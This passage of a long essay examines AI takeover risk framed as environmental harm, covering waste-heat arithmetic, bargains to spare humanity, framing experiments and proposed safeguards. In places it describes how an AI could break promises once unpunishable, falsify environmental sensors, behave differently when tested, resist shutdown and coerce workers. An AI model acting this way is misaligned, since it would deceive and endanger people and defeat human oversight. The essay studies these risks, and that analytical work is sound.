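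If its goal is logarithmic, each doubling of a share is worth the same, so the first few units matter far more than later ones. The AI then maximises

(1 − w) ln(1 − x) + w ln x

The AI gains by moving resources to people until the last unit is worth the same whether people or the AI has it. At that point (1 − w)/(1 − x) = w/x, so x = w. The table applies both rules to the Sun's output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts.

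| Weight on people | Share under a linear goal | Share under a logarithmic goal | What the logarithmic share would supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 0 | One millionth | Sunlight for about 2,000 Earths |
| One billionth | 0 | One billionth | Sunlight for about two Earths |
| One trillionth | 0 | One trillionth | Indoor food for everyone, but only 1/450 of the Earth's sunlight |

A technical argument from Yudkowsky seems to favour the linear case. If training gives an AI a messy goal with a hundred parts, at least one part can probably always use a little more energy, and that part is enough to make the AI enclose the Sun. But an AI with such a part need not take everything. If its own projects have linear value and only its concern for people is logarithmic, its best choice is x = w/(1 − w), which is practically the same as w. It would take nearly all the sunlight but still leave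 the hole.

The logarithmic formula favors people because it makes leaving them nothing infinitely bad for any weight w above zero. It also assumes that the AI would spend their share on living humans rather than on something similar that it likes better. If w is exactly zero, people get nothing under either formula, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect something very close to that. Nobody knows which formula would better describe an AI's concern for people. Most people's preferences are closer to logarithmic, since a second house is worth less to them than the first.

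### Trade and caution

An AI with no concern for people might still spare them if somebody made it worthwhile. Before a takeover, while humans can still switch the AI off, they could let it grow in return for a promise to look after them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* that the AI would have no reason to keep the promise once nobody could punish it. Even if the promise was sincere, the AI might not keep it after becoming far more intelligent, just as adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four.

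Some agents can trust each other without any threat of punishment. Researchers at MIRI designed a program called FairBot, which cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it, and they proved that two FairBots always cooperate. But this works only between agents that can read and understand each other's code, and people cannot read today's AIs well enough to know what they would do as superintelligences.

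The philosopher Will MacAskill is more hopeful about deals with earlier systems. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, he recommends training AIs to be very averse to risk, paying them for their work, and building institutions that let people make credible contracts with them. A risk-averse AI, like one with the logarithmic goal, would value its first gains most, so it would prefer a modest certain payment to a gamble on owning everything. Such contracts might prevent a takeover but would offer little protection after one.

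David Matolcsi proposes a stranger kind of trade in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). If humans somewhere kept control of AI and spread through space, they could run many simulations of worlds like ours, each so realistic that a young AI inside could not tell it from reality. If the AI took over and left people free on their Earth, the humans running the simulation would reward it with ten real planets. An AI that had just taken over our world would have to consider that it might be in one of these simulations.

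If the AI assigns probability p to being in a simulation, sparing the Earth gains it ten planets with probability p and loses it one with probability 1 − p. For an AI that values planets equally, sparing the Earth is worthwhile if 10p > 1 − p, or p > 1/11 (about 9%). The AI would also have to commit to sparing the Earth before it became clever enough to find out whether its world was real.

Soares had objected to similar schemes because humanity's chance of success might be tiny. If success required 75 coin tosses to all come up heads, the few surviving civilisations could not provide even one star for all the others. He also thinks the survivors might have better uses for their planets. Matolcsi doubts that the odds are nearly that bad, and would give up some of his own share. His proposal is unusual because its goal is a habitable Earth, and he would give up much less for people kept only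 as software. But the proposal depends on what an AI believes about simulations, which nobody can test.

*Epistle to the Successor*, which addresses a future AI directly, makes a simpler appeal to caution, advising the AI to preserve the biosphere because it will learn much more later and may come to want what it preserved. Restoring an ecosystem could take more resources than leaving it alone. But an AI might respond to this argument by keeping samples and records, which would take up far less room than a living planet. *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* puts humanity's chance of survival at 10 to 40%, and holds that our best hope is that even a misaligned AI would see some practical benefit in preserving us.

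Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that an AI that took over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either from its own preferences or from trade with aliens or other distant civilisations. He allows a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a 68% chance that people would be kept alive, and he adds a little for AIs that care a great deal or do not want to expand. A reader of the notes accepted the reasoning but put the chance of any such motive at no more than 10 to 15%. Using the midpoint of that range, 12.5%, the same multiplication gives 10%.

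### The first years of expansion

Sparing the Earth could also slow an AI down, because the AI would have to start growing here, where the mines, factories and power stations already are. If it kept growing, it would eventually have little need for the Earth, since, as *On Eating the Sun* points out, the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years.

Suppose a powerful AI sent 1,000 tonnes of self-copying machines to an asteroid, and industry on Earth and in space then doubled at the same rate. In fewer than nine doublings, energy use on Earth would reach about 400 times its present level, at which point the waste heat would be lethal. By then the machines in space would weigh 400,000 tonnes, about as much as a loaded supertanker. The move into space would come too late to protect the Earth unless the AI held back industrial growth on Earth.

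Greenblatt thinks that holding back would probably delay the AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Christiano also guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. These estimates depend on how fast the AI's industry doubles. Suppose the AI would otherwise build industry on Earth up to 5,000 times its present size before expanding into space, but stops at 50 times to keep the climate survivable. It then starts in space with a hundredth of the equipment and needs about seven extra doublings to catch up. That takes about seven weeks if its factories double every week, and about seven years if they double every year.

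A patient AI would lose very little by waiting even seven years. The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies permanently out of reach, but slowly. The region that a spacecraft could ever reach at almost the speed of light has a radius of about 16.5 billion light years, which shrinks by about one light year a year. The region's volume therefore shrinks each year by a fraction of 3 ÷ 16.5 billion, or 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. An AI that discounted the future by just 1% a year would lose far more by waiting.

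| Time for factories to double | Delay | Share of reachable resources lost | Loss to an AI that discounts by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 7 weeks | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.1% |
| One month | 7 months | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.6% |
| One year | 7 years | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 7% |

Greenblatt's estimate that the delay would forfeit well under a billionth of what an AI could gain thus holds for patient AIs whose factories double in a few months or less. But even that small a fraction can be a large amount. The reader who was sceptical of Greenblatt's odds imagined an AI that loses one point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses. Killing eight billion people would be as bad for it as losing eight million stars, so it would give up the Earth's share of sunlight, a tiny fraction of one star's output, to keep them alive. But if 10²⁰ stars are within reach, a delay of seven weeks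 would lose it more than two billion of them. This AI would therefore leave a hole in its shell of collectors to let sunlight reach the Earth, but it would not slow down to protect the climate. It would do better to move people into shelters.

Greenblatt notes that impatience in an AI makes the Earth's prospects worse but a takeover less likely. An AI that cared mostly about the near future would gain less from a long struggle for power and would be more willing to accept a deal with people now.

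Competition is more dangerous, because even a patient AI might be unable to accept the delay. If two AIs were racing for control of the Solar System and one of them stopped at 50 times present industry, it would soon have a hundredth of its rival's equipment. It could then lose everything, including the power to protect anyone. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, more likely than an AI killing us simply because it did not care about us at all and wanted our resources.

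Soares expects one AI to win quickly, before a long race can develop. The FairBot result also suggests that superintelligences able to read each other's code could agree to hold back. They would have reason to only if at least one wanted to save the Earth and could persuade or compensate the others to wait.

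## What the environmental framing makes clearer and what it hides

An AI that moved people into shelters while it overheated the Earth would ruin the environment without causing human extinction, while one that released a plague could kill everyone without ruining the environment. Tallinn's framing and the standard argument therefore draw attention to different outcomes and suggest different safeguards.

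### Malice, consciousness and a cause of death

Tallinn uses gorillas and thermostats to show that an AI could be deadly without hating anyone or being conscious. The examples explain the danger well, but the standard argument already includes this point. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarizes the case in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, including the premise that a superintelligent AI would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect.

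The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters*, an essay on the same book, disputes the point for both arguments. It claims that we cannot predict what an AI will do without knowing whether it is conscious, and that much of Yudkowsky and Soares's case makes sense only if machines become conscious. This does not change the physics, since a million power stations release the same heat whether or not the system that built them is conscious. It might matter to why a system would keep building them, but chess programs pursue victory very effectively, and few people think they are conscious.

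Avoiding talk of machine minds may also do less for public understanding than its advocates hope. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked Americans for their views on AI before and after reading about language models or recommendation systems. Some read human-like descriptions, and others read the same content in plainer terms. Among the 815 people included in the analysis, the wording made little or no difference to views on issues such as losing control of AI. The views of a separate group of 97 shifted substantially after they read openly alarming articles. The experiment covered only one sitting, so years of human-like language could still have an effect.

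A clearer advantage of the framing is that it names a physical cause of death. In *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* (Truthdig, 2023), Torres complains that nobody has given a plausible account of how an AI could kill everyone. The essay quotes Bostrom on tiny factories that release nerve gas everywhere at once, and Yudkowsky on microscopic machines that multiply in the air and could blot out the Sun. Defenders of these scenarios can reply that a superintelligence would have technology that looks like magic to us, but Torres answers that once magic is allowed, anything could happen, including our survival.

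Scientists understand how waste heat, greenhouse gases and the loss of farmland kill people, and we can estimate how much industry that would take. But this answers only part of Torres's objection, because it doesn't explain how machines would come to run an industry 50 or 400 times the present size, or why nobody would stop them.

The environmental framing at least draws attention to what AI itself depends on. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that almost none discussed the material, economic or political conditions AI needs, such as chips and server farms. One exception was a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that improvements in AI will eventually run into shortages and the laws of physics. Many of the other papers instead defined dangerous AI by its consciousness or sentience. The review left out the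 books and blog posts where much of this debate takes place, so it may exaggerate the neglect. A related criticism is that safety researchers assume a stable world with working power grids and supply chains, and never ask whether their safeguards would hold if energy or minerals ran short.

### Other species, and Torres's change of mind

Torres's 2022 Salon essay gave the fullest argument for including other species. If an AI could wipe out humanity in pursuit of some goal, by the same reasoning it could destroy the whole biosphere. Torres therefore called superintelligence "an environmental risk" and compared it to climate change, which is an unintended consequence of burning fossil fuels. More powerful technologies are likely to have more disruptive unintended consequences, and superintelligence would be the most powerful technology ever.

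The essay also explains why a list of prohibitions might not help. An AI told to bring about world peace might destroy all life, because no one would be left to fight. If its makers forbade that, it might put everyone in suspended animation, and if they forbade that too, it might control people's minds. Torres thinks we could go on finding loopholes forever. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the same difficulty mathematically, with an AI that sacrifices whatever its designers forgot to protect.

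Including other species changes how we rank disasters. By the standard argument, a plague that killed only humans would be about as bad as anything could be, but most wild animals would survive, and many would do better without us. Rapid warming of 6 °C might leave many people alive while destroying a large share of other species. Some writers doubt that the loss of wildlife would make things worse. Torres quotes MacAskill, who finds it plausible that wild animals' lives are on average worse than nothing. Tallinn left the matter open, telling Edge that humanity had not worked out how to take animals and ecosystems into account.

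Torres wanted a protest movement against superintelligence modelled on the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and was setting up a Campaign Against Advanced AI. Its "weak" strategy would be to strictly regulate research towards AGI, and its "strong" strategy, which Torres leaned towards, would be to halt that research.

By the following year Torres had changed position, writing in the Truthdig essay that the arguments had once seemed "somewhat convincing" but no longer did. Torres also rejected the Salon essay's argument that even a small chance of extinction is an enormous risk because the loss would be so great. By that logic, Torres wrote, you should never sneeze again if someone warns you that your next sneeze will blow up the universe. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, is "quite skeptical" of the predictions of doom and treats extinction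 by AI only as a hypothetical case. In October 2025 Torres went further in Truthdig, accusing Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding a transhumanist agenda behind their concern for safety.

The 2022 essay is therefore no guide to what Torres thinks now. But the later criticism is mostly about exotic weapons and the motives of the people giving the warnings. It barely covers the more ordinary ways Earth could become uninhabitable, and does not discuss whether machine industry could overheat the planet or take its farmland.

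The 2025 paper also gives a moral reason to care about the cause of death. Torres holds that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. On this view, years of famine would be worse than a sudden, painless end. Other philosophers think the loss of all future generations is a further harm, which would be the same however people died.

### Where the comparison with pollution fails

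Governments have a lot of experience controlling pollution, even when polluters plan and resist. Before governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that destroy ozone, companies had lobbied against controls. But regulators knew who owned the factories, and instruments could detect the chemicals. The companies' managers also depended on the same environment as everyone else, and courts could fine them. A powerful AI might not need breathable air, and the threat of legal penalties might not deter it.

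Torres recognised this problem in 2022. An AI that thought a million times faster than a person would experience a minute as about two years, giving it plenty of time to stop somebody from switching it off. This speed would help it plan more than build, because concrete would take just as long to set. People might therefore have time to notice a new power station even if they could not outwit the AI building it.

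An AI that was damaging the environment could also interfere with the evidence. If it ran the sensors, people could not rely on measurements of air and temperature to warn them. According to *الذكاء الاصطناعي.. هل يكون «الرجل الذي بقي» مفتاح إنقاذ العالم؟* in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, the International AI Safety Report for 2026 found that current models cannot yet escape human control. But they are getting better at recognising tests and hiding some of their behaviour. The article adds that an off switch is useful only if people know when to press it.

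The comparison with pollution also suggests that there would be time to react, since most environmental damage builds up over decades. Researchers disagree about how much warning to expect. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, reports that most researchers who worry about AI are less convinced than Yudkowsky and Soares that a single system will suddenly become unstoppable. Even *AI 2027*, a fairly extreme forecast, predicts that several AIs will gradually become more capable and power-seeking over years, with many chances to catch them.

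Even if the optimists are right about this, rising temperatures would come too late to be a useful warning. Waste heat would match present climate change at 50 times today's energy use. If machines accounted for all the growth, they would by then be using 98% of the world's energy, and a government that had waited for the temperature to rise would be trying to regulate an industry far larger than the one that served people. Earlier signs would be more useful, such as mines and power stations that need no human workers, or machine users outbidding farmers across whole regions.

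### Surviving without control

In his Estonian World interview, Tallinn imagined an AI that sedates everyone into smiling, and said that being "alive but not controlling the future" could be "even worse" than destruction. The environmental framing he later adopted does not cover this outcome, because the air, the temperature and the harvests could all be perfect.

In Exame's *Superinteligência fora de controle pode ser mais perigosa que arma nuclear* (2026), Soares discussed similar suggestions from some researchers, that AIs might keep a few humans in a kind of zoo or breed them as people bred dogs. He does not think these outcomes especially likely, and he would want an international ban on superintelligence in any case. People inside the industry also describe the danger as a loss of control. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander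 Wang, wrote in 2026 that we should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.

Whether captivity under an AI would be worse than extinction depends on the conditions. Many people would choose a comfortable zoo over extinction, but few would choose permanent sedation. In either case, the captives would depend on the AI never changing its plans, so a habitable Earth would not be secure. This makes losing control a danger to the environment, and people would still lack control even if the environment were protected.

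Both can also fail at once. An essay written for Imagining the Digital Future (2026) describes a scenario in which companies and governments keep control of their own AIs but cannot protect people from uncontrolled ones that cause pollution and war on an unprecedented scale. The environmental framing describes the pollution well but would leave out the war.

### Confusion with data centres

"Environmental risk" is an unfortunate label because most people associate AI and the environment with data centres. In Reia, Forelle and Wang's *Reimagining AI for Environmental Justice and Creativity* (2025), the economist Jonathan Colmer complains that newspapers portray AI as a "planet-eating" technology. He points out that data centres' share of the world's electricity use had long stayed at 1 to 1.5%, even as internet traffic grew 25-fold, because equipment became more efficient. The rapid growth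 in 2025 makes that record less reassuring, but he is right that a large number means little until we compare it with other uses.

The confusion leads to opposite mistakes. Someone who learns that data centres use under 2% of the world's electricity may dismiss Tallinn's argument, even though it is about an industry that does not exist yet. A reader may also hear of a town whose wells are running low and take this as the first stage of the catastrophe. Zhu and Zhu treated the Earth's heat imbalance in much the same way when they proposed a tenth planetary boundary.

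The remedies differ as well. Clean electricity and efficient chips reduce the harm from today's data centres, but they could help a self-copying industry grow faster. Colmer wants prices to reflect the social costs of energy and water, which would work only while somebody could make the machines' owners pay. A ban on superintelligence would not help the town with the failing wells, which needs rules on water.

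### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Some critics would object to Tallinn's framing even if everyone understood it. In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already causing harm. Torres made the same complaint, with particular concern for marginalised communities. Bareis and colleagues argue that politicians and the public have limited attention, so focusing on one possible future leaves less attention for other problems.

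The philosopher Huw Price, who founded the Cambridge centre with Tallinn, replied to *Nature* in *Big bang, low bar*. He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less probable it must be before we can safely ignore it. This is close to the reasoning Torres ridiculed with the exploding universe. Price's principle is sensible for risks supported by some evidence, such as a fault in an aircraft, but there is no evidence for Torres's example. Their real disagreement is about which kind of risk advanced AI poses.

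*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests whether talk of existential risk makes people worry less about present problems. In three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in total, some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results. The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, and how much they would matter.

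The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the average ratings. An asterisk marks changes that were not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the large number of comparisons.

| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 Americans) | Study 2 (1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons) | Study 3 (4,800 Americans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
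| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

Only the fall of 0.42 supports the critics, but it narrowly missed statistical significance, and the larger third study did not replicate it. In every group of the third study, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

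This is good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines crowd out other worries. But the critics' main complaint is about money, expertise and lawmakers' time, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result leaves those questions open. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looked at wider evidence and found the charge of distraction largely unsupported, because attention to present harms had not fallen and had sometimes grown. Attention to those harms might have grown more if people had talked less about extinction, but nobody can observe that directly.

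*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field should not draw a sharp line between catastrophic harms and others. This is partly right for environmental harm. Rules that protect farmland and water would help people now and would also slow an economy that was beginning to crowd people out, but they would not help with an AI that could ignore them.

### Whether anyone has tested the framing

Nobody seems to have tested the environmental framing. The headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments were about existential threats in general. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard before and after a 13-minute talk by Soares and a longer discussion. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked 111 AI experts about arguments for AI safety. Both papers deal with the standard argument or related ones.

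The closest thing to a comparison of framings is an informal poll, AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. About 570 Americans estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment, read one argument, and estimated it again. AI Impacts lists the arguments in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. None is about the environment, though one is that AI will dominate us as we dominate other species, which is half of Tallinn's gorilla comparison.

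In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% left them unchanged, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. The arguments that did best were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people misusing their power, dangerous new tools, and events moving too fast. Arguments about AI as a new kind of agent did less well. This might favour an account in which companies gradually use up the land, but the results were very noisy. A dummy argument, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music, ranked third for being "compelling". In an early round the arguments came with counterarguments, and three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them.

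Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. There were 18 messages on six themes, and each person repeatedly chose the most and least compelling of four. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues think people respond to dangers they can relate to their own lives. The environment was not one of the themes. Losing food and clean water is easier to imagine than a takeover by software, so Tallinn's framing might do better than the existential risk messages did. But people might also hear it as one more warning about the climate.

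A proper test would give similar people either the standard argument or the environmental one, at the same length. Researchers should then ask them what they think the danger is, as well as how worried they are. If many readers of the environmental version just wanted more efficient data centres, the framing would have failed even if it had alarmed them.

### Which safeguards are real proposals?

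The framing brings to mind the tools that people already use against environmental danger. Only some of these are actual proposals for AI.

| Safeguard | Who proposes it for AI | Would it reach an unintended change to the planet? |
|---|---|---|
| A hazard study before building | Tallinn, for dangerous technologies in general | Yes, if the study can predict the change |
| The treaty on environmental modification | Apparently nobody | No |
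| A cap on the world's energy use | Apparently nobody | Yes for waste heat, but not for other causes |
| Limits on advanced chips | Yudkowsky and Soares | Indirectly, by preventing superintelligence |
| A legal duty to be able to switch AI off | Two members of the US Congress | Only while the switch works |
| No self-sustaining AI | Tallinn | Yes, by keeping machines dependent on people |

Tallinn's model for a hazard study is LA-602, the Manhattan Project report on whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. He told Edge he wanted "more reports like that". The fear was that a bomb would heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, and that the fusion would heat more air and spread. The physicists Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller compared the energy fusion would release with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. They calculated that the losses were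 always greater, so the reaction would die out. They still recommended further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

The report is dated August 1946, a year after the first nuclear test, although Tallinn said that the analysis came six months before the test. Physicists had made earlier calculations during the war. The project also assessed its own bomb, with no outside review. Weapons physicists could be badly wrong. In 1954 they expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium.

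A study like LA-602 would suit part of Tallinn's argument well. The Earth's heat balance also depends on gains and losses, and scientists could work out beforehand how much energy use or fluorine gas would be dangerous. They could not do the same for the AI's behaviour, because no known equation gives the conditions under which a system will stay under human control. Tests are also less reliable, since an AI, unlike nitrogen, may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

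### What environmental law covers

The 1977 convention on environmental modification, known as ENMOD, is the treaty whose subject sounds closest to Tallinn's fear. It covers techniques for changing the Earth or outer space by deliberately manipulating natural processes. Its members promise not to use these techniques against one another for military or other hostile purposes if the effects would be widespread, long-lasting or severe. By its own terms, the treaty does not hinder peaceful uses.

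ENMOD would not cover an AI that overheated the planet as a side effect, because the change would be neither deliberate nor hostile. The cooling by machines that Tallinn describes would be deliberate, but the treaty still would not cover it because the AI would have no ill will, a point central to his argument. ENMOD could apply if a government used an AI to ruin the climate of another member state, but that would be an ordinary attack with a new weapon.

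Other international law is more relevant because it applies even without hostile intent. States have a general duty to take reasonable care that activities under their control do not seriously damage the environment beyond their borders, and to assess major projects that might do so. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that this duty of care extends to the climate and includes regulating private companies. A government could therefore break the law by letting machine industry grow until it endangered neighbouring countries, even if the government meant no harm.

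These duties bind governments, which control companies through permits, inspections and fines. The duties could do a lot about the slow economic route to an uninhabitable Earth, where owners and officials still have power, but they would do very little once an AI could ignore the officials. No court could repair the damage afterwards.

### Limits on chips and on independence

Yudkowsky and Soares want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. According to a review on Magzter, they would ban anyone from having more than eight of the most advanced AI chips without oversight. Eight such chips need roughly 10 kilowatts, about as much as four electric kettles. Machines would have to use some 800 billion times that much power before waste heat made most of the inhabited world lethal. The chip limit is so low because they are worried about what an AI could work out, and a system could plan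 a plague with very little electricity.

A cap on energy would be easier to enforce than a cap on chips, since large power stations are hard to hide and satellites can detect their heat. If the cap held, it would keep the Earth from overheating. But it could create false confidence, because an AI could take over the world's government and industry without using more energy than people use today.

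Recent American bills also focus on human control of AI rather than on keeping the environment habitable. Al Bayan reports that Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill in July 2026 that would require large developers to be able to shut down their models. Companies that disobeyed an emergency order to slow or stop could face fines of up to $20 million a day. The bill that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced in September would ban superintelligence, which it defines by the ability to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, whether or not the AI harmed the environment.

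Tallinn's call not to build self-sustaining AI fits his environmental argument best, because machines that depend on human workers also depend on a planet where those workers can live. Inspectors could also check for this independence more easily than they could check an AI's goals, by looking at whether mines, chip factories and power stations could run without staff.

The line would be hard to draw, though. No single company would make AI self-sustaining. One would automate a mine and another a repair shop, each for a good commercial reason, and the last step might look no more dangerous than the first. Governments could instead choose a few essential stages, such as making the machines that make chips, and require people to run them. Even then, an AI that needed workers would have a reason only to keep them alive and working, and it might be able to get them to do what it wanted by paying,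 deceiving or threatening them.
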